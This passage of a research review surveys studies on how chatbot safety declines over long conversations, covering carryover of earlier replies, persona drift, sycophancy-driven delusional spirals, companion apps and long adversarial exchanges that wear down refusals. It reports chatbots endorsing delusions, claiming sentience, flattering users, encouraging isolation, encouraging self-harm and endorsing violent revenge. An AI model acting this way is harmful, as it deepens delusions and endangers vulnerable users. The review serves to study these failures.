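Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted mistakes in a much more mundane task. They gave models a number for each word in a list and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. At the hundredth turn (again a question and its answer), the largest models were still nearly perfect if their history was correct, but accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers raised the share of planted errors in the history. The conversations were the same length, so the errors themselves must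 have lowered accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a downside of in-context learning, since a model trained to continue text will continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to conversations with distressed people. A good reply to them depends on what they said before, whereas a running total has one correct value whatever the tone of the conversation. Simhi and colleagues found persistence in all three of their models, including a Qwen model with reasoning switched on.

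Recognising a mistake doesn't always remove its influence either. In one experiment in *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and had to judge it before solving the puzzle themselves. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly called the draft wrong, it did much worse than it did without a draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than they did without one. The GPT-OSS result resembles what happened with Gordon, although the experiment involved arithmetic. ChatGPT described to him the danger in Adam Raine's chats and later followed a similar course with him.

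In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real multi-turn chats and found that models also carry errors and habits of style from one reply into the next with ordinary users. In one example, a user asked for code using one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from its first answer that caused a bug in the second. When the researchers hid the earlier answer, the model got the code right.

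Together, these experiments make it very likely that a model's earlier replies can cause later bad ones. But none of them involved a person in crisis, and results from arithmetic tasks can't show how strong the effect is when the subject is suicide or delusion.

### What happens inside the model

Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of persistence in the models' internal states. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. The researchers took the arrow for the first token of every answer, averaged the arrows for refusals and for lapses separately, and measured the angle between the two averages.

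The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. The wide angle for refusal means that a model's internal state has to change a lot to switch between refusing and not refusing. Behaviours with wider angles also tended to have higher traces (the rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match).

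Many of these switches were also incomplete. When a conversation moved from one state to the other, the direction of the model's internal state turned through only about 77% of the angle between them on average, so some of the old pattern remained even when a reply broke it. The researchers describe the model as "geometrically trapped".

That description goes further than the evidence. If incomplete moves held a behaviour in place, the most persistent behaviours should have the least complete moves. But hallucination, the least persistent of the three, had the least complete moves, at 48% to 71% of the angle, while switches on SORRY-Bench covered 94%. Shuffling the questions also removed most of the persistence in refusals but left the angles almost unchanged. The wide angle therefore seems to be a stable feature of how these models represent refusing, and it doesn't by itself keep a conversation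 stuck. Some of the angle may come from wording, because refusals tend to open with the same few phrases and the measurement uses the first token. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not show causation.

### What changes as the history grows

Repetition may help explain why harmful replies become more likely over a long conversation. Nam and colleagues varied how many times a wrong answer appeared in the conversation history of three small models. After one wrong answer, average performance on multiple-choice questions fell by 10% to 42%, depending on the model. After five, the total drop was 24% to 62%. Performance fell almost steadily between one and five repetitions, as one would expect if the effects of earlier replies accumulate. If only the last reply mattered, five wrong answers would lower performance no more than one.

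The surrounding content can also shift what a model says or does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on moral dilemmas, political questions or requests that raised safety concerns, gave them a task, and then asked again. By "belief" they mean only what a model states or which action it selects, so their results don't depend on whether a model believes anything.

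After debating another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of the questions. This rose to 72.7% when the other model deliberately tried to persuade it over ten rounds. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position much less often, on 24.9% of the questions after debate and 27.2% after deliberate persuasion. Even without anyone arguing with it, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts with a political leaning.

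In the persuasion experiment, the models' stated positions shifted within the first few rounds and then levelled off, but the actions they chose kept changing over later rounds. Asking a chatbot only for its views could therefore miss a continuing change in what it does during a long conversation. In the reading experiment, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question and found no consistent reduction in the shift. They conclude that the overall framing of the material had more influence than any particular facts. Removing the worst sentences from a long, bleak conversation might likewise leave most of its influence in place, although the researchers did not test this.

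These figures show how far models can shift, but the shift isn't always towards harm. For each safety question, one model in the pair would answer and the other would refuse. Claude's refusals often persuaded its partner that a request might be dangerous. Geng and colleagues also cite security research in which people deliberately used long exchanges to weaken a model's safeguards. They did not measure how long a shift lasts, and they don't know what mechanism produces it.

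Drift can also level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tracked how far several models strayed from their instructions, using GPT-4.1's predictions as the standard of comparison. The models strayed early, then hovered around a stable level and tended to move back toward it after straying unusually far. The Markov chain predicts the same settling, but these conversations lasted only about 8 to 10 turns and concerned shopping, flights and text formatting. It is hard to know whether a model that levels off by turn 8 would still be level at turn 300.

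### Attractor states

Some conversations end up in much the same place wherever they start. Researchers call such an endpoint an "attractor", a term from physics and mathematics. In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of its Claude model, left to talk freely, tended to move towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language. The company called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

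*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for attractors, patterns that conversations settle into, in 20-turn debates between models on topics such as social policy. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies settled into a style and content characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the other's characteristic style and content. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners on average, and GPT-4.1 nano about two thirds. Models also picked up habits from each other. Partners of Claude Haiku began commenting on the conversation itself, and partners of some other models became more flattering.

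A model that picks up flattery from another model might also pick it up from a person. An exploratory forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, includes a few trials in which one copy of a model played a human user. One copy of xAI's Grok asked another for help with a spreadsheet, and several turns later both were writing in capitals about video games and fantasy football. Claude mostly found inventive ways to say goodbye. Another small study, *Mapping LLM attractor states*, started from 1,000 long chats with real users and asked a DeepSeek model how it "felt" at the end of each. The answers fell into five groups, but these largely followed the content of the chats and might disappear if the question were worded differently.

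An attractor isn't necessarily harmful. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) had models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, then gave them dangerous scientific requests. The models responded safely more often than they did without the conversation. Overall, the safest responses came after conversations that had reached the spiritual bliss attractor. Ko and Geiping also found that when models discussed a topic without assigned sides, they settled on moderate support or opposition rather than pushing each other towards extremes.

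Attractors could explain why a long conversation would keep heading in one direction, which a two-state chain can't explain. But most of this evidence comes from models talking to models, and people, unlike a second copy of a model, change the subject, go to work, or mention the chatbot's odd remark to a friend. A user who is isolated and has taken up the chatbot's phrases does less of this and repeats more of what the chatbot has already written. Researchers have not yet directly tested whether such a user pulls a conversation towards an attractor in the way that a second copy does.

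## How do closeness and agreement draw user and model further in?

Experiments with trivia questions and running totals can isolate the effect of an earlier reply, but they don't show what happens when users grow attached to a chatbot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chat logs of 19 users who had grown attached and reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067.

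All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking. About half talked about the chatbot as a sentient being, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### What the chat logs contain

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as declaring romantic interest or claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored every message against them, with the three preceding messages for context. To check the scores, three people labelled each of 560 sampled messages, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 78%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.57. Agreement among the human readers was 0.61 on a similar measure.

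Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms (116, compared with 8 misses), and its accuracy varied widely by code. A majority of the human annotators confirmed 11 of 12 messages that Gemini had labelled as the chatbot expressing romantic interest, and 13 of 14 labelled as false claims of sentience. But they confirmed only 4 of 13 labelled as the chatbot giving the user or their ideas grand significance, so the reported rate of 37.5% of chatbot messages for that code is probably too high.

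Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot expressing it within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high, and the odds of it claiming or implying that it was sentient were 3.9 times as high. The probability of a romantic reply could not have risen sevenfold, because about a fifth of all the chatbots' messages were romantic. If the usual chance of a romantic reply within three messages was 50%, odds 7.4 times as high would make it 88%.

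That is still a large rise, but part of it may come from mixing different people's logs. One participant's log supplied 31% of all the messages. Some logs recorded love affairs, while others were mostly about physics or mathematics. A romantic message from the user probably comes from one of the love affairs, where the chatbot was likely to be romantic anyway. The topic of the questions caused the same problem in Simhi and colleagues' refusal experiments.

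For the user, rapport is a feeling of being known and liked. It also appears in the conversation as a pattern of pet names, declarations and promises, which the model continues as it would any other pattern. After forty affectionate replies, another is likely, whether or not a machine can feel affection.

Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This shows only that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, because the calculation compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. Three quarters of the way through, for example, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 250 left and a conversation of 100 has 25, whatever anyone has just written. Romance may well keep people talking, but long conversations may also give romance time to develop.

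### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

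The paper's main text says chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but its introduction and a chart put the figure at one third. In a later summary, Moore and colleagues state that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. The main text apparently gives the figure for discouragement by mistake.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. When human readers checked ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, they agreed with the label on only three, so the true share could be much lower than a third. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, so the percentage largely describes how chatbots answered a couple of people. Still, what one of those chatbots wrote is alarming. A user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested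 that he try to resurrect her first, and endorsed violent revenge if he still wanted it afterwards.

Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who exchanged affectionate messages with a chatbot for a year without harm, so the logs, like the lawsuits, can't show how often affection or flattery leads to harm.

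### Which way does the influence run?

When a user and a chatbot both express a delusion, they may be reinforcing each other, or the chatbot may only be echoing a belief that would have grown anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using the same 19 users' logs. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and found that about 15% of the users' messages and about 29% of the chatbots' messages did.

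In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The user and the chatbot can each influence the other and themselves, which gives four directions of influence. For each direction, the researchers estimated how strong the effect is at first and how fast it fades. Effects add up when new ones arrive before earlier ones have faded. The table gives the half-life of a single message's effect, counted in messages by whoever is being influenced, and the average accumulated effect on the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

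| Direction | Half-life | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.5 messages | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 0.8 messages | 1.5 times |
| User to own later messages | 2.4 messages | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.5 messages | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message has by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but about four fifths of that effect is gone one reply later. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies starts weaker but lasts longer. If every reply endorses the delusion, the combined effect grows to about four times that of a single reply. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start sharp rises in delusional content and chatbots tend to sustain it. On average, the chatbot's agreement with its own earlier replies mattered more than agreement between the chatbot and the user.

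This fits the carryover experiments well, including their limits. The effect of a single push almost disappears after ten replies, and even the effect of consecutive pushes stops growing at about the same point. The two-way loop can sustain a delusion for longer, because the user's and the model's messages keep renewing each other.

The statistical model fitted the data much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence that the chatbot does more than echo the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this is not proof, because it shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's. A sleepless night could produce the same pattern by making someone write more delusional messages for hours, which would draw more delusional replies. The labelling may also have exaggerated how long delusional messages persisted. The labelling model read the three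 previous messages along with each new one, so a delusional message could have affected how it labelled the next few. An experiment that deliberately deepened people's delusions would settle the matter, but it would be unethical.

### Praise and the quieter kind of agreement

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister. If it replies that he handled her brilliantly, that is agreement sycophancy, and he may notice the flattery. If it instead asks how he plans to protect himself the next time she does this, that is perspective sycophancy, because without praising him it has adopted his view that she was the aggressor.

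Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a user's real conversation history affects a model's agreement with them. For two weeks, 38 US college students used GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions in one continuous conversation and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these histories, or short memory profiles drawn from them, and asked for advice on personal disputes. A language model judged whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

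The memory profiles increased agreement sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. In Llama, full conversations with the user raised sycophancy by 25%. Invented conversations unrelated to the user raised it by 15%, so part of the effect came from having any history at all. A summary of a few facts about a person can evidently raise sycophancy as much as the whole transcript, or more. A model with memory switched on may therefore begin a new session with some of the agreeableness it showed in the last one.

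Perspective sycophancy required more specific information about the user. The students compared explanations of political topics that a model had written with and without access to their history. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could work out those views, which GPT-4.1 Mini did for 71% of students and Claude for 45%. Even then, the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A person in a delusional spiral tells the chatbot far more about their outlook than these students did about their politics, but nobody has measured whether this increases the mirroring.

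Chatbots with memory can also agree falsely by confirming events they have no record of. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of such chatbots, includes questions about events like these and classes a confirmation as memory-level sycophancy. A false confirmation could convince an attached user that they and the chatbot share a past that never happened.

Emotional closeness is separate from agreement. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoMPASS* that a chatbot can agree with a wrong sum without any emotional bond, or pursue a bond that the user never asked for. Moore and colleagues' logs contain plenty of both agreement and closeness, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

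### How agreement can mislead a rational person

Agreement might seem dangerous only to people who are vain, gullible or already unwell. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a user with none of these weaknesses. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence. The question under discussion, H, has two possible answers. In the researchers' example, vaccines are either safe (H = 1, the truth) or dangerous (H = 0), and she starts out undecided, at 50% each. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

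1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the false answer with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it is sycophantic and gives whichever report best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
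4. The user updates her belief. Her new belief in each answer is proportional to her old belief multiplied by how probable the report would be if that answer were correct: p(H | report) ∝ p(report | H) × p(H).

The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. A fact that points towards danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so hearing one multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. A fact that points towards safety divides those odds by 1.5.

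Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always chooses whichever of its two facts better supports the opinion she voices. When she voices the false opinion, she hears a misleading fact if at least one of the two is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she voices the true one, she hears a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). An impartial chatbot would give her a misleading fact 40% of the time whatever she said. The table shows what happens to her as misleading facts begin to outnumber accurate ones.

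| Surplus of misleading facts so far | Her belief in the false answer | Chance that the next fact misleads her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 5 | 88% | 58% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% |

At first, the agreeable chatbot misleads the user no more often than an impartial one would. But if the early facts happen to favor the false answer, she voices that opinion more often, and the chatbot finds more facts to support it. Once she has heard three more facts for the false answer than for the true one, the next fact is more likely to push her further from the truth than back towards it. Under these rules, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the false answer despite hearing only true facts, compared with fewer than 1% of users with an impartial chatbot.

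The chatbot in this model has no memory, so the earlier conversation affects its replies only by changing what the user believes and therefore what she says next. A spiral could begin through this effect alone, and in a real chatbot the earlier conversation also influences replies directly.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Half did when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but the problem was still measurable when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that they also estimated how far to trust it, lowered the rate much more. Warned users were still at increased risk when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, because moderate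 flattery is harder to detect than constant flattery.

Even with both fact-checking and user warnings, the risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot once sycophancy reached 20%. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts misled a warned user more than one that made things up, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias. Fact-checking and warning labels would therefore help, but neither replaces reducing the sycophancy itself.

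Real users are less rational than this one, but most of them also hear from other people. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar theoretical result and tested it with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then showed them two more examples. When the examples didn't depend on the participant's guess, 29.5% of people found the rule. With GPT-5.1's default behavior, 5.9% found it, and participants' confidence rose about as much as when the chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a delusion, but the result shows that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

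### How a model leaves its assistant character

Chatbot companies train their models to write as a helpful, level-headed assistant. In persona drift, a model gradually moves away from that character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this drift inside three openly available models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

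They had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and then the same questions as itself. The model's internal state during an answer can be pictured as an arrow, as in Simhi and colleagues' work. The researchers averaged the arrows for each character, and then for all the characters together. The Assistant Axis is the direction from that overall average to the average for the ordinary assistant. The position of any later reply along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model's state was.

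Moving the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers artificially pushed the models away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed other identities, including human lives with birthplaces and careers. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply with harmful requests presented as role-play.

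The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models being tested stayed close to their assistant character during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to describe its inner experience drew it away from that character, while practical questions and requests for checklists kept it close.

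The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. The model's earlier position mattered much less, so there was little sign that drift has momentum. A distressed conversation may therefore keep a model out of character mainly because each new message is distressed. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, since it shapes what the user writes next.

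The further a model was from the assistant character, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next turn (correlation 0.39 to 0.52), and it rarely complied when it was close. Leaving that character doesn't always lead to harm, though. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Three case studies show the movement in conversations with simulated vulnerable users. In one, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen hedged at first, but later assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. In another, a user had decided never to talk to anyone else. Qwen promised to be their lifelong companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the third, Llama at first cautiously described itself as an assistant. As the user grew more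 attached, it claimed that their relationship was special, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea. In each case, the model's position on the axis fell as its replies got worse.

These models were small by current standards, and a person or another AI model played the vulnerable user. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations in very long coding sessions, the main one running to 9,643 steps by an AI agent. Some models drifted substantially, although coding had kept Lu and colleagues' models in character for 15 exchanges. Compacting the history did not reliably undo the drift.

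Singh and colleagues tested how eight recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond to growing attachment. Another model played four users, among them a widowed retiree looking for something to do. Each user began with an ordinary request, then over up to 12 exchanges increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, as someone they loved, or as a replacement for other people. When the simulated users did all three, six of the eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than in ordinary conversations. The researchers told the simulated users to keep escalating even if the chatbot resisted, so the study measures how models respond to pressure, not how often such conversations happen.

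The size of the effect is uncertain too. Two judge models scored every reply, and their scores led to different conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, including seven where the effects pointed in opposite directions. The scores did agree on which models encouraged attachment more than others. Models from the same company behaved much alike, which suggests that training choices matter more than a model's size.

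### When support becomes harmful

Some products, such as Replika, an app that people use as a friend or romantic partner, offer closeness as their main purpose. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with nine simulated users. Most had symptoms of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and one belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions of these users. After some introductory conversation, the simulated users took Replika through 25 risky scenarios, for 1,674 exchanges in all.

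GPT-5, acting as the judge model, classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring. When the simulated user had just stated a risky intention, it labelled 71.8% of these supportive or mirroring replies harmful. Its safety labels matched a human's on 87% of the 250 exchanges that the researchers checked. Supporting a dangerous plan is harmful almost by definition, so the 71.8% is less telling than how rarely Replika did anything else. It redirected the user in 3.3% of its replies and set a boundary in 1.4%. Over the whole test, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, compared with 35.7% on Character.ai, another companion app.

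Many of the harmful replies went along with obvious dangers. In the scenario about a trauma survivor's substance use, for example, GPT-5 labelled 56.2% of Replika's replies harmful. But with the depressed users, Replika did best where the danger was most explicit. None of its replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, compared with 46.9% in one about withdrawing from other people. There, it wrote: "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A filter for suicide or violence probably wouldn't stop that reply, and a lonely person might find it very kind. If they believe it, they will have fewer people left who might notice that something is wrong.

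Warmth can also help people, so removing it from chatbots would be a poor answer to these failures. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. They also note that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, which requires a listener who doesn't recoil. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact, and one in which some Replika users said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Other research they review links companion chatbots to greater loneliness on average, though lonely people are presumably also more likely to seek one out.

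A chatbot can be warm without agreeing. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in realistic conversations, scores unwarranted agreement separately from genuine empathy, so kindness doesn't lower a model's score. Lu and colleagues saw warmth without agreement in their own case studies. They replayed the conversation about isolation while holding Qwen near its assistant character, a method called activation capping. Qwen still comforted the user, but it also encouraged them to connect with other people.

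## How much does safe behaviour decline as a conversation grows?

Carryover from earlier replies, growing closeness and persona drift should all make a chatbot's replies worse as a conversation goes on. Most measurements find this decline, but its size depends on the model and the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 11 percentage points more often when researchers added 350 earlier messages from real conversations. Safety fell much faster in three small open models, by 56 to 78 points over about 100 messages with a simulated user who kept pressing the same harmful request.

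### Replaying real conversations to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the logs of 18 of the 19 users whose conversations they had already studied. They cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and selected those that clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. This gave 589 different conversation histories. They used some for more than one behaviour, and counting these repeats brings the total to 677 histories and 12,591 messages.

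To replay a history, the researchers gave a model the transcript up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They discarded each reply after GPT-5.1 scored it, so the transcript for the user's next message still contained only the original chatbot's replies. A model that would have changed the subject at the fourth message therefore had to answer the sixth as though it had gone along with everything. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1 had agreed with the majority of human readers on about 80% of messages (a kappa of 0.51).

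The table covers three of the behaviours and gives the share of replies that showed each one. Each column uses only the histories chosen for that behaviour, so the rates describe unusually troubled conversations rather than ordinary use.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
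| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-5.4 showed far less than all three. Reasoning more before answering made little difference. Larger models were not reliably safer either. When one user recalled promising to make the chatbot feel things, the small GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the full-sized GPT-5.4 replied that the user's words "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me".

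The smallest Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in about one reply in eighteen (last column). A test that counted only harmful statements would have ranked it among the safest models.

### What 350 earlier messages changed

Moore and colleagues tested longer conversations by restoring up to 400 of the messages that came before each 20-message window and running GPT-5.4 again. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no added messages and in 41.1% with 350 added. At the test's average message length, 350 messages come to about 49,000 words, the length of a short novel. The longer histories also made GPT-5.4 show more delusional behaviour and discourage violence less often.

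The 11-point rise is a rough estimate. The self-harm histories came from only six people. The 30.0% covers all of their windows, while the 41.1% covers only windows with at least 350 messages before them, so the two figures come from somewhat different sets of conversations. The researchers repeated the analysis on a constant set of windows for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. They also scored a reply to every user message in a window, though some messages may not have called for discouragement. The judge model read the added messages too, which could have changed its scoring standard as well as GPT-5.4's behaviour.

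The researchers favoured windows that made sense without the earlier conversation, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. Earlier messages ought to matter most when they are needed to understand later ones, as they were when Austin Gordon wrote "quiet in the house".

A longer history usually contains more bad replies, so the decline could simply be the carryover effect. The researchers checked this with a regression, which estimates how much each of two quantities contributes when the other stays the same:

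y = α + β₁ × (N / 100) + β₂ × (p / 0.1)

Here y is the chance that a reply shows a certain behaviour, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed that behaviour. The starting level is α, β₁ is the change for every 100 added messages, and β₂ is the change for every 10-point rise in p.

With p held constant, each 100 added messages raised relationship behaviour, such as declaring romantic interest or claiming a unique connection, by about 6 percentage points. They also raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. GPT-5.4 had shown relationship behaviour in 11.1% of its replies in the short windows, so 6 points is an increase of about half. Added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. Sycophancy may have had less room to grow, since GPT-5.4 already praised or affirmed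 the user in 62% of its replies to the short histories chosen for that behaviour.

Repetition of the same bad behaviour therefore doesn't explain the whole decline. But the regression doesn't control for what the user wrote. A hundred more messages in a conversation with someone in a delusional spiral include about fifty from that person, and any of the affection, distress or theories in them could have influenced GPT-5.4. A hundred more messages about recipes might have had no effect. The figures are therefore best read as the effect of longer conversations of this kind, not of length alone.

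### A user who keeps asking

Most harmful conversations in the lawsuits and chat logs developed without anyone trying to break the chatbot's safeguards. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, instead studied a user who wants something harmful and won't give up. They tested three downloadable models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. A second copy of the same model played the user. The two opening requests were for medical advice that should come from a professional and for information about building weapons.

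Salmani and Lewis count "depth" in single messages after the opening request, so depth 11 is the chatbot's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. In the short experiment, both sides wrote two versions of every message, so each conversation branched into 2,048 paths. Branching at every message is impossible over 101 messages, so in the long experiment they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of safe replies, with the medical request first and the weapons request second.

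| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% / 100% | 46% / 55% | 28% / 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% / 100% | 43% / 61% | 22% / 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% / 100% | 38% / 52% | 15% / 36% |

Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six combinations, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by another 19 points over the next 45. Testing six replies would have caught most of this decline, while testing only the first would have missed nearly all of it. The slower decline after the sixth reply still matters because it continued long after the effect of a single lapse should have faded.

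Growing pressure from the user apparently did not cause the decline. Llama Guard also scored the simulated user's messages and generally rated more of them as safe as the conversation went on. After a depth of 30 to 40, about half or more were safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If the chatbot had responded only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too.

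Salmani and Lewis suggest that the history was responsible, since the earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies remained in the context. The user's messages may also have become milder simply because the user no longer needed to argue once the chatbot had begun to help. These milder messages were not necessarily easier to answer safely. "Can you explain the second step?" looks harmless by itself, and a classifier may well pass it, but the answer can be just as dangerous as the one before.

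The size of the decline is uncertain because a single automated classifier labelled the replies and no human reviewers checked its labels. Another judge might label partial refusals, or medical information given with a warning, differently. The classifier could also become stricter about replies that follow a long adversarial exchange. Errors that increased as the conversation grew would look like declining safety, while constant errors would affect the measured levels of safety more than the trend.

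Two requests are also too few to show how common the decline is. The medical request ended 10 to 22 points lower than the weapons request, depending on the model, so the subject matters. Neither request concerned suicide or delusion. Like the simulated user, a distressed person may keep returning to one subject, but usually without a fixed plan to obtain a forbidden answer.

### Simulated users with different vulnerabilities

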